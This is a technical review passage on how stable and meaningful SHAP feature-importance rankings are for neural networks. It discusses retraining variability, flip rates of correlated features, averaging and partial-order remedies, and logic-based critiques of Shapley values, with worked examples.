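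Apicella and colleagues compared explanations of individual inputs from integrated gradients and three other methods, but not SHAP. All four methods showed broadly the same pattern, which makes it more likely that the pattern comes from the networks and would also appear in SHAP values. Averaging over many inputs could still weaken it in a global ranking.

Fixing the seed for the initial weights makes a ranking easier to reproduce because everyone then explains the same network. But it doesn't make the ranking more representative of the many networks that training could have produced.

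*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of retraining with the effect of drawing a new background sample. They changed the random seed for one while holding the other fixed, and measured how much the explanations of individual predictions disagreed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two smaller data sets, which had 392 and 988 rows. Changing the background sample caused more on the two larger ones, which had about 45,000 rows each. This is probably because additional training data makes retrained models more alike, while a background of 100 rows remains just as noisy. Some of the disagreement measured when the background changed may have come from the sampling of coalitions, which the software didn't fully control.

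### Few samples and many features

Biological datasets often have far more features than samples. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2025) used 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza, with measurements of 4,896 proteins, 491 lipids and 138 metabolites. The networks processed each kind of molecule in a separate branch, then combined the branches to predict whether the cells were infected.

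In the main stability experiment, ten networks were trained on the protein and metabolite data for each setting, and DeepSHAP ranked the molecules. Some of the metabolites with the best average ranks were in the top 1% in one run and near the middle in another. Others had poor average ranks but occasionally came close to the top. A biologist who trained a single network could easily have picked one of these as a promising marker of infection.

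The networks separated infected from uninfected samples perfectly on held-out data in every run, with all three kinds of molecule. A random forest trained on the top 10% of molecules also did well, although a random 10% might have been enough for such an easy problem. Infection probably changes so many molecules that networks can rely on different ones and still classify samples correctly. An unstable ranking may therefore be good enough for choosing inputs to a new model, but it is a poor guide to which molecules to test in the laboratory.

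Claborne and colleagues also added between 100 and 4,000 columns of random numbers to the metabolite data. The more columns they added, the less the ranking of the real molecules resembled the original one. Adjusting the layer sizes to compensate helped when the protein branch started with 128 units per layer, but it reduced the networks' accuracy. When that branch started with 512 units per layer, the rankings were more stable without any adjustment.

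### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used much more data and far fewer features. They predicted goal difference from 17 event counts, such as shots on target, tackles and saves, in 5,396 matches from Europe's five leading men's leagues. They trained a neural network and a random forest with five random seeds each, and changing the seed also changed the background sample.

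On held-out matches from the same leagues, the network's global SHAP rankings had an average correlation of 0.909 between seeds, compared with 0.990 for the random forest. This is the most stable result for a neural network among these studies, but a high correlation across the full list doesn't guarantee a stable top five. With 17 features, swapping the first and the seventh still gives a correlation of 0.91.

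Tsai and colleagues then used the same models to explain 17 matches played by a university team in Taiwan. The network's average correlation between seeds dropped to 0.231, while the forest's stayed at 0.988. They suggest that the network's instability reflects a lack of settled structure in university football. But the forest's rankings for the same matches were almost identical across seeds, which counts against this explanation.

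The network may instead have been responding to unfamiliar inputs. The university matches varied in length and format, so their event counts could differ a lot from those in professional football. Training does little to constrain the output on such inputs, as with the unrealistic inputs that marginal SHAP creates, so networks trained from different seeds can extrapolate differently. A decision tree gives constant predictions beyond the range of its training data, which leaves less room for disagreement. The small number of matches may have made the problem worse, since differences between networks on individual matches are unlikely to average out over so few.

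When a network is retrained with a different seed, its ranking can stay the same on test data that resemble the training data but change on data that don't, such as data from a new population. The stability check therefore has to use the inputs that the ranking is meant to describe.

### When a ranking survives retraining

The amount of data relative to the number of features seems to affect a ranking's stability most. The network with a fairly stable ranking had thousands of matches and 17 features, while the very unstable one had 60 samples and thousands of molecules as features. Gan and colleagues also found that most methods were less consistent on data sets with very many features. With few samples, many different networks fit the training data equally well. Correlated features have a similar effect because a network can use one in place of another. No study here varied only the number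 of samples, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

The type of model matters too. Tree ensembles had more stable top features than the small network in the freight study and more stable full rankings in the football study. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, found a similar gap between 32 neural networks and 100 boosted-tree models that interpreted driving scenes. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which equals

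W = [1 + (m − 1)·r] / m

where m is the number of models and r is the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings. W was 0.07 for the networks and 0.32 for the trees, which corresponds to average correlations of about 0.04 and 0.31.

The networks' rankings were more consistent than the near-zero correlation of 0.04 suggests, because it again covers the full list of features. For the single most important feature, the trees were no more consistent than the networks. The rankings were also for individual scenes, which the two types of model received in different forms. The paper names both SHAP and integrated gradients as its attribution method, so the comparison isn't a clean test of SHAP.

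Random forests have a built-in advantage because they average many randomly varied trees. Each retrained forest in the freight study averaged 300 trees, while each retrained network was a single random model. Comparing a forest with an average of many networks would be fairer.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The football network had a slightly smaller prediction error than the forest, and the lung-cell networks' rankings changed even though their predictions were perfect. Gan and colleagues found no general association across their data sets between a method's accuracy and the stability of its rankings. To find out how stable a particular ranking is, an analyst has to retrain the network several times and compute the ranking each time.

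## Why correlated features trade places, and what can be reported instead

Suppose that two features, x1 and x2, are near duplicates. Both follow a standard normal distribution, their correlation is 0.99, and the correct label is their average, (x1 + x2)/2. One training run produces network A, which computes 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2. Another produces network B, which computes 0.3·x1 + 0.7·x2. The two are equally accurate, and each explains 99.9% of the label's variance. Their mean absolute SHAP values are:

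| Network | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Average of A and B | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Retraining reverses the ranking of the correlated features by marginal Shapley value, and their average values are tied. Conditional Shapley values shrink the gap to 0.405 against 0.399, but retraining still reverses the order.

Correlation matters here because it makes an uneven split cheap. A network with weights 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d has a mean squared error of

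2·d²·(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. For A and B, d is 0.2 and the error is 0.0008. If the features were independent, the same split would give an error of 0.08, or 16% of the label's variance, and training would correct it. At a correlation of 0.99, the weights can drift ten times as far from an even split as they could at a correlation of 0 before the error reaches the same level.

### Faithful, stable and complete

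Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads turned this situation into a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026. It concerns three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- Faithful: the ranking never puts one feature above another when the network scores them the other way round.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every network in the set.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order.

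The theorem is that no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model in a set if one model, network A, scores x1 above x2 and another, network B, scores x2 above x1. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other. If it puts x1 above x2 for A, it must do the same for B, because a stable ranking doesn't change between models. But B scores x2 higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to B. If it puts x2 above x1, it isn't faithful to A for the same reason.

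The paper's definition of faithfulness is stricter than the one above. It requires the ranking to include every ordering found in the network's scores, so a ranking that left x1 and x2 unordered would also fail. Under that definition, faithfulness and stability contradict each other even without completeness. The weaker definition is more useful because it allows a ranking to be both faithful and stable if it gives up completeness and leaves some pairs unordered.

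The result is slight, as the three researchers partly concede. In an appendix, they call Arrow's theorem much deeper, because it shows that even voting rules that take every voter's ranking into account can't meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Their own result is only the obvious point that a fixed ranking can't agree with models that disagree with each other.

Two neural networks can have the same expected error but rank features x1 and x2 in opposite orders. This is easy to show if the features are statistically interchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change the distribution of the data, including their relation to the label. Swapping the weights attached to the two inputs in any trained network then gives a new network with the same expected error, but with the two features' scores exchanged. If the training procedure also treats the two inputs alike, each order is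 equally likely, so the ranking of the pair is random. This argument doesn't require the features to be correlated.

Other results in the paper don't carry over to networks. The best known, that boosted trees overweight one of two correlated features by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), depends on assumptions about how often each tree splits on each feature. At a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the formula gives 5.3, but the measured ratio of splits was 2.0 for the simplest trees and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. The researchers checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. This guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real trees satisfy them. The paper gives no such ratio for neural networks, and it labels an extension to very wide networks as conjecture.

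### How often two features swap

Few real features are perfectly interchangeable, so the more practical question is how often a given pair changes places. Suppose an analyst retrains a network many times and records the difference between the two features' global scores each time. Let the gap be the size of the average difference, and let the spread be the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, then

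flip rate = Φ(−gap / spread)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The flip rate here is the chance that one retrained network puts the two features in the opposite order to their long-run averages. Two independent retrainings disagree when exactly one of them is reversed, which has probability 2p(1 − p) for a flip rate of p.

| Gap divided by spread | Flip rate | Chance that two retrainings disagree |
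|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |

Even when the gap between two features' attributions is as large as the spread, two people who each train one network would disagree more than a quarter of the time about which feature ranks higher.

The researchers compared the formula's predictions with observed flip rates for 1,325 correlated pairs from six data sets. For ratios between 0.5 and 1, the predicted and observed rates were both about 23%. For ratios below 0.5, which included half the pairs, the formula predicted 40% but the observed rate was 18%. The researchers call this conservative because the formula overstates the risk of a flip, but it is also least accurate for the closest pairs. The good match elsewhere is partly a result of taking the ratios and flip rates from the same models.

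They also recommend a z-test, where z is the ratio times √M for M retrained models. They treat a pair as stable once z reaches 1.96, which is a mistake because the test shows only that the long-run order is probably real. The next network may still reverse it. By their formula, a pair that just passes with five networks has a ratio of 0.88 and a flip rate of 19%. With 25 networks, a ratio of 0.39 is enough to pass, and the flip rate is 35%. To judge whether a single network's ranking would survive retraining, an analyst should look at the ratio itself.

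### Twenty networks and 435 pairs

The paper's main experiment on networks used a breast cancer data set with 569 samples and 30 features. Several features, such as radius, perimeter and area, measure the same tumour geometry. The researchers trained 20 networks, scored the features with KernelSHAP, and counted a pair of features as unstable if its flip rate was above 10%, which means at least three networks disagreed with the majority about the pair's order.

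For comparison, they also computed a single network's scores 20 times, with different background rows each time. Any flips in this control come from noise in the explanation.

| What varied | Unstable pairs, out of 435 | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| the network | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |
| 50 background rows | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
| 200 background rows | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |

Twenty random rankings would have a mean flip rate of only about 0.41 by this measure, so 0.28 is closer to chance than to zero. The largest perimeter and the largest area, with a correlation of 0.98, changed places in 40% of the networks but never in the control.

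KernelSHAP noise can't explain the result. The researchers attribute it to random initial weights, but the experiment doesn't establish that. They warn that each seed also used a new split into training and test data, which made the rankings from boosted trees look less stable. They report no fixed-split result for networks, and the control used one fixed network, so part of the 87% probably comes from the changing data.

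Correlation doesn't explain all of the instability. According to the paper, 69% of the 435 feature pairs (301) join features from the same correlated group, so at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs must join features from different groups. With only 569 samples, the networks probably had considerable freedom in how they used the features, even those that weren't near duplicates.

### Correlated features that stay in order

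Correlated features can also keep a stable order. The researchers tested their method on records of 32,581 loans, in which a borrower's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86. Two other pairs had correlations of 0.50 and 0.58. None of the three pairs was unstable. Age contributed about three times as much as credit history, so the small differences between training runs never reversed their order.

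Features therefore trade places when they are both correlated and similarly important. The paper's subtitle, which refers only to collinearity, overstates the case. It is less clear how similar the features have to be. In one simulation with boosted trees and a correlation of 0.9, features whose true effects differed by 0.2 had a flip rate of 48%. There were no flips in another simulation in the same paper, although the correlation was the same and the true effects, 1.1 and 0.9, also differed by 0.2.

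The researchers also surveyed 77 public data sets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. They call this a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true rate is close to the threshold. But by their figures, a pair with a true rate of only 5% also crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. If such pairs were independent, a data set with 30 of them would have about a 90% chance of being counted as unstable. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common, but 68% could be too high or too low.

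### Averaging over retrained networks

The remedy that the paper favours is to train M models, compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP in every one, and rank the features by the average. Averaging leaves the gap unchanged but divides the spread by √M, so the flip rate of the averaged ranking is

Φ(−√M · gap / spread)

To bring this down to 5%, the analyst needs

M = 2.71 · (spread / gap)²

models. That is three models for a ratio of 1, eleven for a ratio of 0.5, and about 120 for a ratio of 0.15. If the features are truly interchangeable, the gap is 0 and no number is enough. One feature will nearly always be slightly ahead in a finite average, and chance decides which. The paper's proof that averaging produces a tie assumes a balanced set of models, in which each feature leads equally often. In practice, the analyst needs a rule for declaring ties, and the z-test is suitable for that.

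The summary of the paper promises that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%. This was true of one simulation, but not of the most unstable pair in the breast cancer data, which was again the largest perimeter and the largest area. The researchers put its ratio at about 0.15. The table compares their results for boosted trees with the formula:

| Models averaged | Observed flip rate | Flip rate from the formula |
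|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 44% |
| 5 | 44% | 37% |
| 10 | 45% | 32% |
| 25 | 30% | 23% |
| 50 | 0% | 14% |

The last row shows zero because the researchers trained only 50 models, and there is only one way to average all 50, so the order could not flip. They conclude that the average has found the true order, with scores of 0.940 and 0.901. But with a ratio of 0.15, z is only 0.15·√50 = 1.06, so the order is still unresolved by their own test.

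The rankings of other pairs stabilized with fewer models. In a German credit data set, a pair that flipped 40% of the time with single models never flipped in averages of 25 models. In Taiwanese credit card data, correlated pairs flipped an average of 4% of the time with 25 models, although two monthly bills with a correlation of 0.95 still flipped 16% of the time.

These tests all used boosted trees, but the arithmetic is the same for networks, and the 20 breast cancer networks give a rough idea of how many are needed. Their mean flip rate of 0.28 corresponds to a ratio of 0.58, and a pair with that rate needs about eight networks. The perimeter and area pair, with a flip rate of 0.40, needs about 43, but that estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 20 networks.

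An analyst can average models trained with different random seeds, without an elaborate way of choosing them. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 200 boosted-tree models with varied settings, discarded the inaccurate ones, and averaged up to 30 that used the features as differently as possible. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, repeated rankings agreed about equally well under this procedure and under plain averaging over random seeds (about 0.98 for both, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the breast cancer data, agreement was 0.38 for a single tuned model, 0.86 for plain averaging and 0.93 for the full procedure.

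In the simulation, a single model with as many trees as the whole collection had the least reproducible ranking. Caraker and colleagues attribute this to how boosted trees are trained. Each tree fits the errors left by earlier trees, so a feature that gets an early lead tends to keep it. Neural networks aren't built up tree by tree, so this result is weak evidence about large networks. But the benefit of averaging depends only on training the models independently.

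With simple decision trees, researchers can list the good models instead of sampling them. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings based on the single best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000. On a bank data set, the ranking from the single best tree had a Kendall's tau of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, meaning that the two put more than half of the feature pairs in opposite order. The ranking from 100 trees had a tau of 0.64. On a banknote data set, the figures were 0.68 for the single tree and 0.93 for 100 trees. A modest number of good models can therefore capture much of what the whole set would show, at least for small trees.

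### Reporting a group instead of its members

In the opening example, retraining changes how credit is divided between x1 and x2, but the total hardly changes. An analyst can therefore report one score for the pair and leave its members unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends this, along with an estimate of the flip rate and a note that the order within the group is unstable.

Adding up the members' mean absolute SHAP values can overstate the group's score. In the earlier example, the network is x1 + 10·(x1 − x2) and the two features are always equal. Their mean absolute SHAP values are about 8.8 and 8.0, which sum to 16.8. But the two large effects cancel for every real input, so the output is x1. If the analyst treats the pair as a single feature from the start, so that both are present or both are missing, the score is 0.80.

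Deciding which features to group is harder. The paper suggests grouping features whose correlation is above 0.5, but this can put uncorrelated features in the same group. If x1 and x3 each have a correlation of 0.7 with x2, all three end up in one group, even though x1 and x3 may be uncorrelated with each other. In the breast cancer data, 301 pairs of the 30 features lie within groups, which is possible only if one group contains 25 features, and reporting that such a large group matters would be close to useless.

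Grouping by correlation can also hide a real difference in importance. It would merge age with credit history in the loan data, although age was reliably about three times as important. A better rule is to retrain the network several times and group only the correlated features that trade places between runs.

### Orders on which all good models agree

A third remedy is to report only the comparisons that hold in every good model. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) put feature i below feature j only if every model in the Rashomon set gives i the smaller score. If the order varies across these models, the pair stays unordered. The result is a partial order, which can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the less important ones.

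Their motivating example used five neural networks. The label was

−8·cos(x1 − x2)·cos(x1 + x2) + 1.5·x3

plus a little noise, and a fourth feature had no effect. The first two features had a correlation of 0.75 and played identical roles. All five networks fitted the data well, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 for a label whose standard deviation was 4.91. Laberge and colleagues then explained the prediction at the input where every feature equals π/2.

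For the true function, x1 and x2 both have a SHAP value of about 4.54 at that point. The averages over the five networks were 3.90 for x1 and 4.65 for x2, which suggests that x2 matters more. Four networks ranked them in that order, and the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, reversed them. Averaging the ranks also put x2 first, with a consensus score of 0.87 out of 1 that made the order look trustworthy. The partial order left x1 and x2 unordered and put both above x3, which is correct. It omitted x4 because the networks disagreed about whether its effect was positive or negative.

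Requiring every model to agree guarantees a consistent order, which requiring only a majority does not. Suppose three networks rank three features as a, b, c; as b, c, a; and as c, a, b. Two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a, so the majority order is circular.

Laberge and colleagues also proved that every comparison in the partial order appears in the rankings by average score and by average rank, because a feature that scores lower than another in every good model also has the lower average. The partial order leaves out the comparisons that do not hold in every good model.

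An application by Laberge and colleagues shows which claims can still be reported when models that fit about equally well disagree. They fitted models to the risk scores that a commercial program called COMPAS had given to people arrested in Florida, then compared a Black defendant of 22 with a white defendant of 54 who had a lower score. In the best model, both youth and race raised the younger man's predicted score. Among models with a training loss up to 2% higher, race lowered his score in some, but his youth raised it in all of them, and age was always the most important feature. Laberge and colleagues caution that their models, which use seven features, only imitate COMPAS, which uses 137.

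### The difficulty with networks

Laberge and colleagues can check the whole Rashomon set exactly for additive models and kernel ridge regression, but they check only a subset of it for random forests. Their method doesn't cover neural networks, so an analyst can only train a sample of networks and see whether they all agree.

Agreement among a few networks is weak evidence. If five networks rank two features in the same order, the 95% upper limit on the true flip rate is still 45%. With 20 networks in agreement, the limit falls to 14%, but requiring more networks to agree also rules out more comparisons. If the mean gap between two features' attributions equals the gap's standard deviation across networks, five networks have a 42% chance of all giving the same order, and 20 networks have only a 3% chance, whereas an average over 20 networks would almost always put the pair in its long-run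 order.

The analyst must also decide how accurate a network has to be to count. A looser limit admits more networks, which can only reduce the number of comparisons on which they all agree. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting how many comparisons remain at each limit, then choosing a limit where a small change makes little difference. The number of networks that qualify is a poor guide to how much they agree. In tabular experiments by Apicella and colleagues, varying the initial weights generally reduced agreement the most, yet it often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy than varying the order of the examples or the dropout.

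Another way to show disagreement is to give each feature's lowest and highest score over the Rashomon set. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) computes such intervals and widens them to allow for relevant features that nobody measured. The analyst states how much error the missing features could account for, and the method then includes every model within that looser error limit. In a data set on loan defaults, the share of a person's accounts with an outstanding balance looked important when it was the only feature, but its interval included zero once the models had more features. A ranking that stays the same over many retrainings can therefore still depend on which features the analyst had.

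Intervals give less information about how features rank than a partial order does. Suppose two features score 0.5 and 0.4 in one network, and 0.3 and 0.2 in another. The first feature scores higher in both networks, but the intervals overlap, since one runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and the other from 0.2 to 0.4.

### The network in use

Averages, unanimous orders and intervals all describe a set of networks, but a hospital or bank usually runs only one. If it runs network A from the opening example, x1 moves the output more than twice as much as x2. The tie between the two features holds for neither A nor B. If the instrument that measures x1 breaks and always returns the average value, A loses 70% of its response and B loses 30%. An engineer who maintains A needs A's ranking, no matter how many other networks rank the features differently.

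*The Attribution Impossibility* reports a loan simulation with 25 boosted-tree models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason for refusal depended on which model produced the explanation. Averaging over the models gave every applicant a single stable reason. But only one model would have refused a real applicant, and its reason may differ from the averaged one. The researchers consider the averaged reason more defensible, but when the two differ, it is the wrong answer for an applicant who wants to know why this particular system refused them.

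One way to remove the conflict is to deploy the average of the networks. By the linearity axiom, the SHAP values of an averaged network are the averages of the individual networks' SHAP values, so the averaged explanation is faithful to the deployed model. In the example by Laberge and colleagues, averaging the five networks' predictions also reduced the error to 0.42, below that of any single network. However, every prediction requires running all the networks.

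The analyst has to average the signed SHAP values across networks for each input before taking absolute values. If one network adds x3 to its output and another subtracts it, the averaged network does not depend on x3, but the average of the two mean absolute scores for x3 is as high as in either network alone.

If only one network is in use, the analyst can publish that network's ranking and mark the neighbouring features that changed places in retrained versions. Readers can then use the full order to understand this network, and ignore the order of the marked features when they want to learn about the data or predict what the next version will rely on.

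## Whether a high score shows that the network relies on a feature

If an analyst has one fixed network, exact SHAP values and a ranking that never changes, the top feature has a large average effect on the value function. But people usually want to know something more specific, such as whether a different value of the feature would have changed a decision. SHAP values can give the wrong answer to such questions, and one group of researchers considers this a reason to stop using them in their present form.

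### A high score for an irrelevant feature

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe a classifier with four features, x1 to x4, that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when x4 is 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 0, because x1, x2 and x3 are all 1.

One definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if keeping those features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

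Here the only abductive explanation is the set x1, x2, x3. Fixing all three at 1 forces the output to 0, but if any of them were free to change, the output could become 1. So x4 is irrelevant to this prediction.

Huang and Marques-Silva compute the Shapley values by averaging the output over all values of the missing features, treating every combination as equally likely. This makes the features independent, so the marginal and conditional value functions agree.

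| Features present among x1, x2, x3 | Value without x4 | Value with x4 | What x4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a total weight of 1/4, so x4 scores 11/64, or about 0.17. The other three features score about −0.12 each. So the irrelevant feature, x4, has the largest score, and someone who wanted to know why the output was 0 would look at it first.

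Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for any number of features from four up. They also prove that at least 2^(2^(n−1)) − n − 3 functions of n yes/no features have a milder problem, in which an irrelevant feature has a score other than 0. For four features, that is 249 of 65,536 functions, or 0.4%. The bound is loose, so the true share could be much higher, but the proof doesn't show that the problem is common in trained networks.

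*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), by the same two researchers, extends the argument to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes. The examples with several classes are easy to object to because the value function averages the class numbers, which means that renumbering the classes changes the scores.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, avoid this objection by using models with numerical outputs. Their simplest example has two features:

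| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), the value x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. The four coalitions have values of 0.75 (neither feature), 1 (x1), 1.25 (x2) and 1 (both). Feature x1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, which averages to a score of 0, while the irrelevant x2 scores 0.25.

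Létoffé and colleagues found the same pattern in models whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and in models that are differentiable any number of times. The problem therefore doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

### Relevance and average contribution

The obvious reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In the four-feature classifier, the output can be 1 only if x4 is 1. As long as some of the other features are unknown, learning that x4 is 1 raises the expected output, and the score of 0.17 correctly reflects this. Relevance depends only on what guarantees the prediction at this input, not on any average.

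Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this reply and hold that an irrelevant feature should have no importance at all. In support, they prove that the smallest sets of changes that produce an adversarial example, which is a changed input that gets a different prediction, never include an irrelevant feature. This gives a rejected loan applicant a good reason to prefer relevance to SHAP values, since changing an irrelevant feature would be wasted effort, but it doesn't show that the averages are wrong.

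The objection is also weaker for a global ranking, because each example concerns a single input. A feature that is irrelevant at every input never changes the output, so its marginal SHAP values are all 0. In the four-feature classifier, x4 is relevant at other inputs, such as (1, 1, 0, 1), where changing x4 turns the output from 1 to 0. Over all 16 inputs, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.19 for x4 and 0.09 for each of the others. All four scores should be above 0, because each feature is relevant at some input.

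The ranking is harder to defend, because switching any one of the four features changes the output at 6 of the 16 inputs, so by that measure they matter equally. Feature x4 scores twice as high because setting it to 1 can only raise the output. Setting x1 to 1 can raise or lower the output, depending on x2 and x3, so its effects partly cancel when those features are missing.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva trace the problem to the value function. They keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output with a value function based on logical explanations. One simple version gives a coalition a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature classifier, x1, x2 and x3 would then score 1/3 each and x4 would score 0.

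Such scores are hard to compute, because showing that a coalition is sufficient requires a proof that covers every input with the same values for those features. Huang and Marques-Silva first raised the relevance objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They considered a class of logical circuits for which ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, and argued that even for these circuits no fast algorithm could compute scores that respect relevance, unless P = NP.

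### Behaviour near an input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that it is not safe to infer from a positive SHAP value that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a value of 0 that changing the feature would have no effect. Analysts often make both inferences.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the background, as the efficiency axiom requires. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. This condition is narrower than linearity in Shapley's axioms. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

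Choose an input, a feature, and a small interval around the feature's value. Then choose two ways in which the output might behave within the interval, such as rising and falling. An analyst sees only the scores at this input and has to decide which behaviour the network has. Let the specificity be the analyst's lowest chance of being right over all networks with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest chance over all networks with the second. The theorem is that

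specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that some background values lie outside the interval, and that the possible networks include ones made of a few linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, because their behaviour near an input determines their behaviour everywhere.

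A network with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the background values be −1 and 1, equally likely, and let the input be 0. By completeness, the score is f(0) minus the average of f(−1) and f(1). Suppose three networks all output 0 at the input and −1 at each background value, so the feature's score is 1 in each. At 0, the first network's output can be rising, the second's falling and the third's flat. The score compares the output at the input with outputs at distant points, so it doesn't determine how the output changes near the input.

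This result describes the worst case, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They took 20 test inputs from each data set, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether they could use the scores to predict whether increasing the feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

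The test of direction was unfair to SHAP, though, because it treated a higher SHAP value as evidence that increasing the feature raises the output. Even in a linear model, a feature with a positive coefficient has a negative SHAP value whenever the feature is below its average. An analyst who looks at a dependence plot wouldn't make this mistake. The test of sensitivity used only the size of the score, so its poor results are better evidence against SHAP.

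The theorem also applies only to an analyst who has the scores at a single input. In the one-feature example, SHAP values at many inputs would trace the whole curve of f, apart from a constant. Taking the mean absolute SHAP value discards that information.

### Testing the network directly

Changing a feature and running the network is a more reliable way to find out what the change does. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and the analyst wants to detect a 1% change in the output when the feature moves by up to 5%. If the output does change by 1% somewhere in that range, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. Each randomly chosen value of the feature therefore has at least a 1 in 5 chance of revealing a change, and testing eleven values gives at least a 91% chance.

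The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect a change of this size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. SHAP can need more runs than that. For the tables, they computed each SHAP explanation with 500 coalitions and 100 background samples, or 50,000 runs.

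A direct test requires a precise question, and its result holds only for the inputs and changes tested. The deletion test on the freight models was a rough test of this kind. Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether it gets a high score.

### Features that act together

The exclusive-or function outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 when only one feature's value is known, so neither feature has any effect alone. At (1, 0), whichever feature is revealed first adds nothing, and the other adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.25.

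Giving both features credit for exclusive-or is reasonable, since changing either one changes the output. But the function (x1 + x2)/2, in which the features act separately, gives the same global scores. For both functions, every SHAP value is 0.25 or −0.25, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for each feature. A dependence plot would distinguish them. When x1 = 1, the SHAP value of x1 is always 0.25 for the average, but its sign depends on x2 for exclusive-or.

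The Shapley interaction index measures such joint effects. For features i and j it is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains neither feature. The right-hand bracket is what the two features add together beyond what they add separately. As in Shapley's formula, the weights add up to 1.

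For exclusive-or at (1, 0), the index is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, while for the average of the two features it is 0. The index also distinguishes 2·x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) from 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3, which have the same Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0. The index for x2 and x3 is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

The number of pairwise indices grows quickly with the number of features, from 190 for 20 features to 499,500 for 1,000. An analyst who already has the values of all 2^n coalitions can compute every index without running the network again, but sampling takes more computation for pairs than for single features. With 20 features, measuring what each one adds to the empty coalition takes 21 coalition values, while doing the same for every pair takes 211.

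Interaction indices for pairs of features may not be enough either. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three yes/no features are 1. At (1, 1, 1), every pair has an interaction index of 0.25, although no two features have any joint effect unless the third is present. To distinguish this three-way interaction from ordinary interactions between pairs, the analyst needs an index for groups of three, and 20 features form 1,140 such groups.

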